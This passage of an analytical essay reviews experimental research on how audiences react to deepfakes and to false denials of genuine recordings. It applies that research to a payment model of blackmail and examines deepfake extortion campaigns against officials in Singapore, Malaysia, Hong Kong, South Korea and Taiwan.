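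PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an experiment with fabricated stories about the Irish politicians Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald. Homemade deepfakes could fool people but did not clearly outperform plain text. For some threats, then, a blackmailer might do as well with forged messages, which anybody could make long before AI. If so, AI has given blackmailers less new power than the realism of the videos suggests. Sexual images are different, because a written description of someone naked is a poor substitute for a picture.

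Whether people believe a fake also depends on what it shows. Barari and his colleagues asked their respondents to pick out fakes from a set of eight news videos. Only 21% recognised a fake in which Hillary Clinton criticised her opponent's tax plan, while 89% recognised one in which Trump announced his resignation. These results suggest that a blackmailer's fake is more likely to be believed if the accusation is modest, though this may not hold for fakes about someone's private life. A president's resignation would be on every news channel within minutes, so a lack of coverage is strong evidence against the video. Nobody expects news coverage of an affair, so an outrageous fake of one might be believed for longer.

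Existing opinions also affect how people judge real recordings. In the same study, half of Republicans but only a fifth of Democrats believed genuine footage of Barack Obama hinting at a deal with the Russian president after the election. The audience's prior suspicion, s, has this effect in the model, although partisans may also reject a recording because they don't want it to be true.

### When people know the recording is fake

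If disbelief fully protected a target, h would be zero. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. They preregistered the experiments, fixing their hypotheses and analyses in advance.

In the first two experiments, Americans watched a one-minute video of John Carter, a fictional local government official, admitting to taking a bribe. He sits in a bar, apparently filmed in secret. In the script, printed in Clark and Lewandowsky's *Seeing is Believing*, he says the money is in a safety deposit box in Jersey and falls silent when someone walks past. Clark and Lewandowsky made the fake by filming an actor and swapping in another man's face. A control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words.

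Before watching the fake, some participants read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with zero labelled "impossible to say". In the first experiment, the average rating was 0.87 among those who had read the warning and seen the fake, compared with −0.40 in the control group. The warned group also thought Carter less suitable for public office.

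That result alone could mean that people ignored the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at the 52 warned participants who said afterwards that the video was a deepfake. Of these, 28 (53.8%) still judged Carter guilty and gave the content of the video as a reason, compared with 12% of the control group.

The second experiment added a real version of the confession and a general warning, which only told people that deepfakes exist. These were the average guilt ratings:

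| Warning | Fake video | Real video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General: deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific: this video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group averaged −0.29. Of the 47 people who had read either warning before the fake and agreed that it was a deepfake, 21 (44.7%) still relied on it to find Carter guilty.

The general warning didn't make people significantly more likely to call the video a deepfake, but it made them less willing to convict based on it, even when the video was real. This favours the doubt hypothesis. News reports about deepfakes may make people less willing to rely on a genuine recording without persuading them that it is fake. The false label on the real video also lowered guilt ratings, though 65.8% of the people who saw that label still found Carter guilty based on the video.

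The third experiment used British participants and a much less serious offence. In the video, Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, apologises to her followers because someone saw her eating a burger. An AI tool generated the fake version from a single three-minute video of the actress telling an unrelated story. The fake's average rating after a specific warning was 1.04, compared with 2.00 for the real video without a warning. Thirty participants accepted that the video was fake, and half of them still relied on it. This experiment had no control group, so part of the 1.04 may reflect what people would have guessed about the rumour anyway.

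Across the three experiments, 64 of the 129 people who accepted that the video was fake still used it as evidence of guilt. The groups were small, so the 50.0% in the third experiment could easily have been 35% or 65% with other participants.

Another problem, which more participants wouldn't solve, is that Carter doesn't exist. Participants had to judge a fictional man from a video that was fake within the fiction. Some may have treated the confession as part of the plot, much as filmgoers accept that a character committed a murder. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this in participants' written explanations, but say they can't rule it out.

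Taken at face value, the ratings give a rough idea of how large h is compared with H, the loss when people believe the recording. In the second experiment, the fake without a warning raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control group. Among people who had read a warning and accepted that the video was fake, the increase was 0.72, about 30% as large. The earlier examples set h at 10 and H at 100. Raising h to 30 increases the most a target will pay over a fabricated recording at q = 0.3 from 14.8 to 20.4. But losses may not be proportional to ratings. If an employer dismisses someone only when she is fairly sure of their guilt, a small rise in suspicion may do the target no harm.

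Many participants who called the fake a deepfake cited something in the video, such as a visual defect, and fewer cited the warning. In the third experiment, 80% of them mentioned the video and 20% mentioned the warning. A target who relies on an official label to clear her name may therefore have less success as visible defects disappear.

### A larger test with a false witness

Larger experiments have since found the same partial protection. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 British participants, who read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a fabricated podcast clip in which a woman said she had seen a local politician at the wheel. A specific warning lowered viewers' ratings of his guilt, but they still rated him guiltier than people who had seen no video did.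 Clark and Lewandowsky also worked on this study, so its result is not fully independent of their earlier one.

In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the convictions together removed only about half of the video's effect on guilt ratings. Discrediting the source may therefore not fully protect a target, since an audience can distrust a witness and still remember the accusation.

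Spearing and colleagues found the persistence somewhat surprising, because corrections often do remove the effect of false information on people's general impressions of a person. They suggest that the false information persisted here because it explained a real event. Someone drove the car, and if people rule out Whittaker, they have no culprit, so they keep using the explanation they have. On that theory, a fake sex tape should have less lasting effect than a false accusation over a real accident, because once people know the tape is fake, there is nothing left to explain. Clark and Lewandowsky's results are some evidence against the theory, because participants knew of no bribe apart from what Carter said in the video, and many still held it against him.

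### Pelosi, Buma and the effect of time

The experiments described so far measured opinions within minutes. For *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (*Communication Research*, 2026), Michael Hameleers and three colleagues followed people for about a week. In 2021, they surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands (Petrova, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, 2026). The participants answered questions at the start, two days later and three days after that.

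Participants in the United States and the Netherlands saw either a genuine speech by a politician or a fake one. In the American fake, Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch fake, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacked immigrants. People in both countries found the fakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but the fakes still lowered their opinion of the politician, especially among the politician's own supporters. American participants did not become more sympathetic to the riot.

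Right after watching the video, some participants read a fact-check that refuted its claims point by point. They believed the video even less than the others did, but thought no better of Pelosi. A general lesson in media literacy had almost no effect. Seeing the video twice damaged Pelosi's reputation more than seeing it once, but did not make the video more believable.

Part of this has a simpler explanation. A video can have low average credibility but still convince a minority of viewers, who could account for much of the fall in approval. Clark and Lewandowsky avoided this problem by examining people who accepted the warning. The fact-check result is harder to explain this way, since lower belief should have brought at least some recovery in approval.

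The harm had mostly faded by the end of the week, which helps a target who has time to wait but not one who faces one of Chesney and Citron's decisional chokepoints. Participants also saw the video only once or twice, whereas a blackmailer can keep posting it.

An extreme fake may also do more damage than a plausible one. In another experiment, with 1,187 participants in the same two countries, a fake with plausible content was more credible, but one with implausible content did more harm to the standing of the Democratic politician it showed. A blackmailer may then face a trade-off between q and h, because toning down the content makes people more likely to believe it, but those who don't believe it may hold it against the target less.

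### Sexual images and people who know the target

Very few experiments test how a sexual image labelled as fake affects the standing of the person it depicts. The closest is a preregistered American survey experiment with 1,904 participants, which placed images of a fictitious politician in a mock social media feed. Explicit AI-generated images lowered participants' ratings of the politician's trustworthiness, competence and leadership, and made participants less willing to vote for them. This is direct evidence that such images can harm a career. But the experiment compared different kinds of image, not labelled and unlabelled ones, so it can't show how much of the harm a label would prevent.

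*Celebrity status, sex, and variation in psychopathy* covers two studies, with 290 and 364 participants, of how people judge those who make and share deepfake pornography and how inclined they are to do so themselves. Blaming the person who made an image doesn't necessarily protect the person in it. A parent might be furious with whoever faked a picture of a teacher and still feel uneasy around the teacher at the next parents' evening.

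Some researchers expect doubt about whether leaked intimate images are real to help victims. They argue that much of the appeal of such images comes from their being real, so people should care less about them as fakes become common. This may well reduce how often strangers share them, but it would do less for someone whose colleagues have already opened the file, and ratings of guilt don't measure that person's humiliation.

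No experiment described here asked employers, partners or acquaintances to judge someone they knew. Making sexual fakes of participants' colleagues would be unethical, but researchers could give managers two equally good job applications and mention that fabricated images of one applicant are circulating online. The managers' choices would be better evidence about h than another rating of a politician.

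People who know the target could be more or less likely than strangers to believe a fake. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review of 40 studies, lists familiarity with the person shown as one factor in how well people detect fakes. A wife knows her husband's voice and body, and can ask him where he was that night. She also has far more at stake than Clark and Lewandowsky's British participants, who earned £1 for a six-minute questionnaire and had no reason to investigate Amelia Palmer. That could make her more careful, or it could make a small remaining doubt much harder to live with. An employer might believe the target completely and still dismiss him because customers are complaining.

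None of the participants was being threatened, either. The experiments measured only how audiences react, but what a target will pay depends on the reaction he expects. If he expects his colleagues to believe a fake that most of them would reject, he may pay far more than he would if he knew how they would react. The audiences also were not told that someone had demanded money before releasing the video. An experiment could test how much knowing about the demand lowers belief by showing half the participants the blackmailer's message along with the recording.

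## Experiments on denying a genuine recording

A guilty target who refuses to pay can wait for the release and then call the recording a deepfake. Researchers can test fairly directly how well this lie works by showing people real footage of a politician, writing the politician's denial themselves and comparing its effect with that of another response. Two groups have done so, and their results for video appear to conflict.

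### Denial compared with silence

The larger project, *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), consists of five preregistered survey experiments conducted with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real incident in which a former politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. The four politicians, two from each party, were Jesse Jackson, John Murtha, Tim James and Todd Akin, according to the supporting material. Of the participants, 11,820 read about the incident and 3,467 watched a clip of it. The written versions came from transcripts of the clips, so both groups learned much the same thing.

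In four of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or issued a denial written by the researchers. One kind of denial appealed to general uncertainty. Williamson's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* summarizes it as "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". The other blamed opponents who would say anything to hurt the politician. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

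Two of the experiments used video as well as text, and the second was an exact repeat of the first. The table shows how much each denial raised support compared with silence. The differences are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

| Date | Text, uncertainty | Text, opponents | Video, uncertainty | Video, opponents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 | no significant gain | no significant gain |
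| November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 | no significant gain | 0.14 |

Political psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 medium-sized. In the 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read about the incident without a response said they would not support the politician. Either denial reduced that to between 32% and 34%. Across all four experiments combined, when the incident was reported in text, appealing to uncertainty raised support by 0.17 and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. Blaming opponents raised support most among members of the politician's own party (0.28), but it also raised support among members of the other party (0.17).

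Denying a video mostly failed. Schiff and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the one exception, an experiment in November 2022. By then, only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22%. The survey also came just after the midterm elections, when party loyalty may have been unusually strong, and it used a different panel of participants. It was larger too, which makes a small effect easier to detect.

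Part of the gap between text and video may come from the wording of the denials. The politician said only that the text story was false, but he called the video a deepfake, which would require someone to have gone to the trouble of making one. The data also predate the spread of easy generation tools, as Williamson notes, so participants had less reason to think that a stranger could fake a convincing clip at home.

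Support can recover without any change in belief, but q, the chance that the audience believes a released recording, depends on belief. Three of the experiments found no significant effect of denial on belief in the scandal. The last experiment, which was text-only, used a clearer question, whether the politician "really said" the words. In the silent group, 44% thought so, compared with 36% after the appeal to uncertainty and 35% after the attack on opponents.

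If q falls from 0.44 to 0.36 in the payment formula, with the same illustrative losses as before (100 if believed, 10 if not) and a payment that lowers the chance of release by 0.4, the most a target will pay drops by about a seventh, from 19.8 to 17.0. In the earlier comparison of threats, scepticism cut the value of genuine material by a third, but that assumed q fell from 0.95 to 0.6, a far bigger drop than any these denials produced. A politician who wins back support from people who still believe the story also weakens the threat, because this in effect lowers H, the loss if the audience believes it.

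It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from deepfakes or fake news. In October 2021, Schiff and colleagues gave 2,996 people a written scandal followed by an apology, a plain denial or the appeal to uncertainty. The appeal to uncertainty beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, while the plain denial did not significantly beat the apology. But the difference between the two denials (0.06) could also be due to chance. Lying about a written report may therefore work about as well as it always did, although Schiff and colleagues point out that widespread misinformation could have made plain denials more effective too.

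### Denial compared with confession

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that politicians benefited greatly from denying a genuine video. In early 2024, 182 participants in Germany, most of them students, watched a genuine clip of either Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, or Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. Both politicians slurred and paused as they spoke. The researchers asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a made-up statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

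On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated Phelan's leadership ability at 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology. For Comey, the ratings were 4.07 and 3.01. The average difference of 1.22 points is roughly one standard deviation, several times larger than any effect Schiff and colleagues measured.

Schiff and colleagues' video experiments compared denial with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology and had no silent group. Slurred speech in a clip can have other explanations, such as illness or exhaustion, but a politician who apologises for being drunk at work rules them out. The 1.22-point difference therefore includes any damage done by the confession itself.

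Grohmann and colleagues' analysis suggests that only about a sixth of the gain in leadership ratings came from participants believing the video was fake. The deepfake claim increased suspicion of the video by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale, and each extra point of suspicion was associated with a leadership rating 0.22 points higher. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of 0.20 points. This could be too high if participants who liked a politician's answer were readier both to rate her highly and to call the video fake. It could also be too low, because a single question measures suspicion imprecisely.

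Confessing can't be equally damaging for every offence, though. In Schiff and colleagues' October 2021 experiment, denial beat an apology by 0.10, while in the other experiments it beat silence by a pooled 0.17. If confessing were always very damaging, denial should have beaten the apology by the larger margin. Perhaps an apology for an offensive remark earns some forgiveness, while an apology for being drunk in parliament confirms the incompetence that Grohmann and colleagues asked people to rate.

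Other differences may have contributed. Half of the videos in the earlier study were somewhat familiar to its participants, and a familiar clip is harder to pass off as a fake. The Germans had no party loyalty to either politician and were unlikely to have seen the clips. They also took part about three years after the first of the earlier video experiments and just over a year after the second, so they had probably seen more news about deepfakes. Even after Phelan's apology, participants' average answer on whether his video was manipulated was 4.09, where 4 meant undecided. Either the apology had not convinced them that the video was genuine, or they understood "technically manipulated" to include ordinary editing.

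A target will choose whichever response works best, so the true liar's dividend is the gap between denial and the better of silence and apology. Grohmann and colleagues' 1.22 points are therefore an upper limit on the dividend for these clips. What a politician says can make people doubt genuine footage more, since the score for Comey's video rose from 3.32 to 4.12 on the same question, but the experiment doesn't show how much better off she would be denying it than saying nothing.

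### Warnings and false labels

A target who calls a recording fake relies on people's knowledge that such fakes exist. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports a 2020 experiment on the effect of that knowledge alone. The researchers filmed an actor playing a politician who wanted to require doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine, and made a deepfake of the same speech. About 1,400 people watched one version or the other. Half of them saw a warning above the video that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said.

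The warning raised people's belief that the video was fake by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale when it was fake and by 0.73 points when it was real. The difference was not statistically significant, so the warning made people more doubtful without helping them tell real videos from fake ones.

A second experiment used a real 2002 clip of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising to protect a woman's right to choose. All 1,925 participants knew his party, so the promise would have seemed odd to them. With the warning, 34.6% agreed that the clip was a deepfake, compared with 24.2% without it. The warning also made people 14.1 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

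Placing the warning directly above the clip probably exaggerates the effect of news coverage, which people may have read weeks before they see a particular recording. It more closely resembles a denial, which usually reaches people together with the recording. The warning was also true, and Ternovski and colleagues observe that a politician could disown real footage just by saying that deepfakes exist. Opponents would then have no false statement to disprove.

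In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a real confession also lost influence after a general warning, but the warning did not clearly persuade more people that the confession was fake.

A third party can also deny that a recording is genuine. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 Dutch adults a genuine video of Frans Timmermans, a European Commissioner, talking about climate policy. Some then read a false fact-check that called the video a deepfake and blamed the climate lobby. Others read one that called the video's claims inaccurate, and the rest read nothing. Both fact-checks made the video less credible by a similar amount, and the effect was still present three days later. In a pretest with 108 people, the video's credibility was 4.37 out of 7 with no fact-check and 3.78 with the fact-check that called it a deepfake.

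Participants found the deepfake accusation less credible than the milder one, and neither accusation changed their support for the policies. Two groups that had seen the same material gave significantly different ratings in the first survey, so chance differences between groups may explain part of the result. Still, the comparison was with silence, and the experiment used video. A guilty minister might do better if a seemingly neutral organisation called the footage fake than if he said so himself.

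Some people doubt a genuine recording even when no one has denied it, as Democrats did with footage of Barack Obama in the study by Barari and his colleagues. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) finds that politics had a similar effect on reactions to a fabricated recording of the Sudanese general al-Burhan, which people distrusted mostly because the story that came with it clashed with their political views.

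One false denial does not seem to make people distrust everything else. Schiff and colleagues found no drop in trust in the media when they compared denial with silence, and Grohmann and colleagues found none when they compared it with an apology. A politician who lies about one recording therefore probably does little to weaken other blackmailers' material. Many such lies over several years might weaken it, but a survey that lasts a few minutes can't measure that.

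### When someone disproves the denial

Falsely denying a recording is risky if evidence may turn up later. Schiff and colleagues tested a simple version of this in their second experiment, in spring 2021, using written scandals. Some participants read the appeal to uncertainty and then a statement from a non-partisan fact-checking organisation saying it had found evidence that the politician did make the comments. According to the supporting material, this denial alone raised support by 0.077 standard deviations compared with silence. With the fact-check, the difference was −0.012, practically the same as silence.

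The politician therefore lost what he had gained by lying but suffered no visible penalty for it. This is only weak evidence that guilty politicians in general have nothing to lose by lying. The initial gain was barely distinguishable from zero, and the margin of error allows for a penalty of about 0.1 standard deviations. The fact-check also concerned a written report about someone no longer in office. A forensic examiner's finding that a video is authentic might embarrass a serving minister much more.

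The size of the penalty for being caught in the lie makes a large difference to the blackmailer. Suppose a denial lowers q from 0.95 to 0.6, and disproving it returns q to 0.95. The table shows the most a guilty target will pay, with the other numbers unchanged, if there is no extra penalty and if the extra penalty is 50.

| Chance that someone disproves the denial | No extra penalty | Extra penalty of 50 |
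| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| 0.1 | 26.9 | 28.9 |
| 0.3 | 29.4 | 35.4 |
| 0.6 | 33.2 | 38.2 |

With the extra penalty, the target does better by staying silent than by lying once the chance of disproof passes about 0.39. The blackmailer can then demand the full 38.2, the same amount as if deepfakes did not exist.

### From a dividend after publication to leverage before it

All of these experiments begin after the recording is published, but blackmail works before publication. A target who could successfully deny the recording, but doesn't know this, will pay as much as one who couldn't. The possibility of denial reduces the blackmailer's leverage only to the extent that the target expects a denial to succeed when he reads the demand.

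A blackmail target has little basis for predicting whether people would believe his denial. He can't test it on a sample of voters, and he probably has a deadline. Because he knows the recording is genuine, he may also find it hard to imagine anyone doubting it. A politician who has watched colleagues dismiss recordings and survive has better information, and might refuse the blackmailer's demand because of it. None of the participants in these studies was in the target's position, so the experiments can't show how far people anticipate the benefit of denying a genuine recording.

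The blackmailer can also try to lower the target's hopes that a denial would work, by sending the hotel receipt along with the video or showing that he knows the names of two witnesses. A provenance record would be even more effective. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the liar's dividend as one minus the probability that a recording is genuine, which makes it zero for a recording with a valid signature. For unsigned recordings, the dividend rises once most authentic recordings are signed, because people start to wonder why a signature is missing. A blackmailer with a signed file could show the target in advance that a denial would fail, although the signature might also help the police identify who made the recording.

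The effect of a denial also depends on who sees the recording. The experiments used voters, or students standing in for them, who had only one statement to go on and nothing at stake. The married man in the earlier example has a wife who can look for a hotel booking. If he calls the video a deepfake and she half believes him, q falls from 0.95 to 0.6. If she then finds the booking, q returns to 0.95, and he has also lied to her. If she finds nothing, q drops to 0.39. When the affair is real, she finds the booking 60% of the time, and with an extra penalty of 50 for the lie, he would do better to say nothing.

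A wife may want to believe her husband's denial as much as a partisan voter wants to believe a candidate's, but the voter loses very little by believing a false one.

Some audiences will act even if they are only slightly suspicious. If John Vassall, the British civil servant blackmailed in the 1950s, had been able to call the material a forgery, his superiors might well have thought it 40% likely that he was telling the truth and still removed him from his post. Lowering q from 0.95 to 0.6 may not change the decision of a security official or a school that has to protect children. The same fall could be decisive for an election candidate, who needs only to keep enough supporters.

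The experiments therefore best support the doubt hypothesis when the target is a politician, the audience is partisan and the material is a document or a written account. Politicians could already deny such material long before deepfakes. The experiments provide little evidence so far that denying a video shown to a spouse or an employer would weaken a blackmailer's threat.

Innocent people are also affected when denials fail against video. Schiff and colleagues remark that public figures who rebut an actual deepfake may find no "truth-teller's dividend" either. If viewers in 2021 ignored a politician who called a real clip fake, they would presumably have ignored a teacher who truthfully said the same about a fabricated one. Unlike the guilty politician, she can invite people to check. They would find no booking like the one that would expose the unfaithful husband, so a search can only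 help her, provided that the recording shows something that would have left a trace.

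## Extortion of officials with fabricated sexual images

Between 2023 and 2025, blackmailers sent several hundred people in East and Southeast Asia, many of them officials, fabricated pictures that showed the recipient in bed with someone. Many recipients had strong evidence that the picture was fake, because colleagues had received the same one with a different face.

### Campaigns in Singapore and Malaysia

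In Singapore's first campaign, blackmailers posted letters to people's workplaces. More than 70 people reported receiving one in March and April 2024, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Extortionary Mails*. Each letter contained an obscene photograph of a couple, with the recipient's face pasted on from a publicly available picture. The blackmailers told recipients to write to an e-mail address, then demanded money from those who did. One 50-year-old lost S$20,000. The police did not say whether this person was an official.

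On 20 April, the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, and two other members of parliament announced on social media that they had gone to the police, according to Bernama's *Singapore Fm, Several Mps Receive Letters With Fake Distasteful Images, Threats* (2024). A lawmaker described the pictures as low-quality and black-and-white, according to a CNA headline reproduced in RSIS's *MPs’ Extortion Plot* (2024).

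By 1 May, the number of reports had passed 170, according to the Singapore Police Force's *12 Persons Investigated Following Police Investigations Into Extortionary Mails Involving Manipulated Photographs* (2024). Officers were investigating seven men and five women suspected of helping overseas syndicates, mainly by supplying bank accounts and SIM cards. They had recovered at least S$115,000, some of it apparently from other scams, and planned to charge a 23-year-old woman with a computer offence. The police did not say who had written the letters.

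The number of reports had more than doubled in the twelve days since the first police warning. New letters may explain part of the increase, but some people had probably kept quiet until they learned that others had been targeted too. The police still mentioned only one payment.

In November 2024, blackmailers in a second campaign sent e-mails that immediately demanded 50,000 USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the US dollar, in return for not publishing a video. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information counted more than 100 recipients in over 30 government agencies within about two days in *Extortionary Emails with Deepfake Images Sent to the Public Service* (2024). They included 12 political office holders, all men, five of whom were cabinet ministers, according to The Star's *Political office holders, govt agencies among over 100 victims of blackmail*. Every e-mail had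 the same text and the same supposed screenshot, apart from the face. As of 28 November, the ministry knew of no financial loss, and it mentioned no arrests or published videos.

In the Malaysian campaign of September 2025, the demand doubled to US$100,000. The Star's *Blackmailed with deepfakes* (2025) names 12 politicians who said they had received the threat, including the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil. The sender posed as a private investigator who had caught the politician misbehaving and, concerned for his future, was warning him before telling the client. The threat came with a grey screenshot of two adults lying in bed.

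Rafizi Ramli, a former economy minister, said publicly that someone seemed to have put his face into an older video. Another member of parliament, Wong Chen, then contacted him about a nearly identical e-mail, according to The Vibes' *Four PKR MPs targeted in deepfake sex video blackmail* (2025). The two messages accused the politicians of being involved with the same man. Sex between men is illegal in Malaysia, so the accusation could have been very damaging if believed. But a deputy minister, Chan Foong Hin, told reporters that he considered the e-mail a scam, not a credible threat, The Vibes' *Govt vows firm action over AI-generated blackmail emails sent to nine lawmakers* (2025) reported. Police opened an extortion investigation. News reports from that week mention no payment, arrest or published video.

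### The same scheme elsewhere

Hong Kong lawmakers received a similar message three days before Singapore's officials did. It also came from a supposed private investigator, who claimed to want "money, not trouble", according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong police investigate emails containing fake images of lawmakers*. Police counted more than a hundred victims from early November 2024. In the Hong Kong government's *LCQ21*, a written reply to a lawmaker that December, a minister said that none of them had lost money, described the images as crude and reported no arrests.

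In South Korea, 30 local councillors, all men, reported e-mails in November 2024 demanding about $50,000 in cryptocurrency. The Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the Next Target?* reports that police told Yonhap News other councillors might not have come forward. Several district chiefs in Taiwan received letters in March 2025, and Taipei Times (2025) reported that police suspected the photographs were fabricated because they all had the same background.

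City University of Hong Kong's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2025) describes the e-mails in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau as one trend that began in November 2024. It probably began earlier, because hospital staff and lecturers in Taiwan had reported such e-mails in 2023, according to Taipei Times' *Police probe ‘deepfake’ blackmail scam* (2023). Police traced the hospital e-mails, which also contained black-and-white pictures, to internet addresses in China and Hong Kong. The shared cover story and pictures suggest that the blackmailers copied a script, but do not show that one gang ran every campaign.

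The scheme is also older than deepfakes. Sixth Tone's *Criminals Doctoring Sex Shots to Blackmail Officials* describes a 2009 case in China in which blackmailers had a photo studio paste an official's face onto a picture from a pornographic DVD. Later gangs used ordinary photo-editing software. These campaigns are therefore good evidence about blackmail with fabricated material but weaker evidence about what AI has changed, since blackmailers can make a grey, blurred screenshot without a modern video generator. AI may have helped more with writing fluent threats in several languages, though none of the police statements reports this.

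Nearly all the officials known to have received these threats were men. Women were the main targets in a study of published deepfake pornography, which did not count demands for money. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched for deepfake pornography linked to the 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and found it for 138 women and nine men, or about one woman in 14 and one man in 500.

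One possible reason for the difference is that the blackmailers were demanding payment for silence about apparent adultery, which hurts a man mainly if people believe it, whereas deepfake pornography of a woman can humiliate her even if everybody knows it is fake. Once such material is on public websites, a blackmailer also has less to offer her, because paying him won't remove what others have posted. Shultz found that Google still listed 47 records from one prolific site more than a month after the authorities seized it.

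### Why comparing messages defeated the threat

Two copies of the same scene with different faces are much easier to judge than a single picture. Suppose an official's colleagues think there is a 30% chance that a screenshot of him is genuine, and then learn that another official has received the same one with that official's face in it. The chance of a matching screenshot turning up might be one in a thousand if the first were genuine, but one in two if it came from a mass mailing. By Bayes' rule, the colleagues' estimate that the first screenshot is genuine falls from 30% to less than 0.1%.

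With the losses used in the earlier examples, the most the official should pay falls from 14.8 to about 4, which reflects the harm a picture can do even when nobody believes it. He should also lower his estimate of r0, the chance of release after a refusal, because the blackmailer gains little by publishing a video that everyone expects to be fake. The blackmailer may not even have a video, since the e-mails contained only a still image.

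Disclosure also protects officials who have not yet opened the extortion e-mail. If they have already read that 12 colleagues received a fake screenshot, they will recognise their own copy as fake.

Officials are reluctant to be the first to disclose that they have received a fabricated sexual image of themselves, because the announcement spreads the accusation and they may regret it if nobody else comes forward. Some Hong Kong lawmakers had received the e-mail more than six months before the wave of reports in November 2024, according to a local newspaper report relayed by Marketing-Interactive. Each official who speaks makes it safer for the next, so disclosures tend to come close together, as they did in Malaysia. Reporting to a central office avoids some of the risk. Singapore's agencies sent their reports to GovTech, the government's technology agency, which could compare the e-mails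 without any official speaking publicly.

Even a minister who really was having an affair could report the fake screenshot along with the other targets. If a genuine video of him appeared a year later, he could cite the earlier fake as a reason to doubt it.

Comparing copies of a blackmail message persuades people that the images are fake only if they see the copies or trust whoever describes them. In 2013, authorities in Shuangfeng County, in China's Hunan province, put up banners denouncing blackmail with fake obscene pictures. Time's *Sex, Lies and Photoshop* found that many people were still willing to believe the photographs were real. Some social media users suspected that the crackdown was a cover for officials who had misbehaved. The politicians in Singapore and Malaysia publicly identified themselves as targets and described matching messages, which gave the public more evidence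 than an official slogan did.

### If every target received a different picture

The blackmailers reused one scene, which made the images easy to compare. If an image were made for a single target, his colleagues' e-mails would contain no matching picture to prove that his was fake. Disclosure would still help a little, because people who hear that many officials have received fakes will be more sceptical of the next one, but it would protect him far less than a matching screenshot.

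Tailored fakes can be easier to disprove than generic ones. A fake that places an official in a particular city on a particular date can be more frightening, but he may be able to show that he was somewhere else. He cannot do this if the picture shows an unidentified bedroom on an unspecified night. To avoid including details he can disprove, the blackmailer needs to know a good deal about him.

Tailoring a fabrication to its target doesn't guarantee success either. The makers of the Hatcher tape aimed it at one man and failed to convince his employer, though many targets lack an employer so willing to back them.

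Tailoring an attack to its target used to make sense mainly for attackers who cared about one particular person. *Exiled Hong Kong democracy activists say they're targeted by fake sexualised images* (The Star, 2025) relays accounts of such attacks. One of the activists, Ted Hui, who lives in Australia, blamed groups loyal to Beijing for the e-mails about him. Ordinary criminals may be starting to tailor their attacks too. *Компромат в три хода* (Булгаков, 2026), an October article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, describes blackmail schemes that combine fabricated material with victims' personal data from databases. As a journalist's account of a trend, it is weak evidence of how common such schemes are. But if software lets attackers make a separate picture and message for each target with little more effort than using a single template, officials can't count on future campaigns being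 so easy to expose.

### Muharrem İnce's withdrawal

Before Turkey's presidential election of May 2023, a Twitter account impersonating another man published what it presented as sex tapes of Muharrem İnce, a minor candidate. İnce said the tapes were fake and withdrew on 11 May, three days before the vote.

In the statement quoted by Bianet, he said his opponents had taken the material from a pornographic site, and complained that the state had failed to protect his reputation during 45 days of attacks. He also denied taking money from the presidential palace, an accusation his critics supported with what he called fake receipts. He described a smear campaign but did not mention any demand. Prosecutors investigated possible blackmail, but the case is better evidence of the harm that releasing such material can do than of how threats to release it work.

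The harm the tapes did is also hard to measure, because a popular candidate might have stayed in the race despite them. DFRLab's *A snapshot of Turkey’s information environment prior to the presidential election* (2023) reports that İnce said his support had fallen after the tapes appeared. A poll released on the day he withdrew put him at 2.2%. He also said he didn't want the opposition to blame him if its main candidate, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, lost to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Kemal Özkiraz, a pollster who had criticised İnce's candidacy, told Bianet that İnce left because he could see he would not get the votes he expected.

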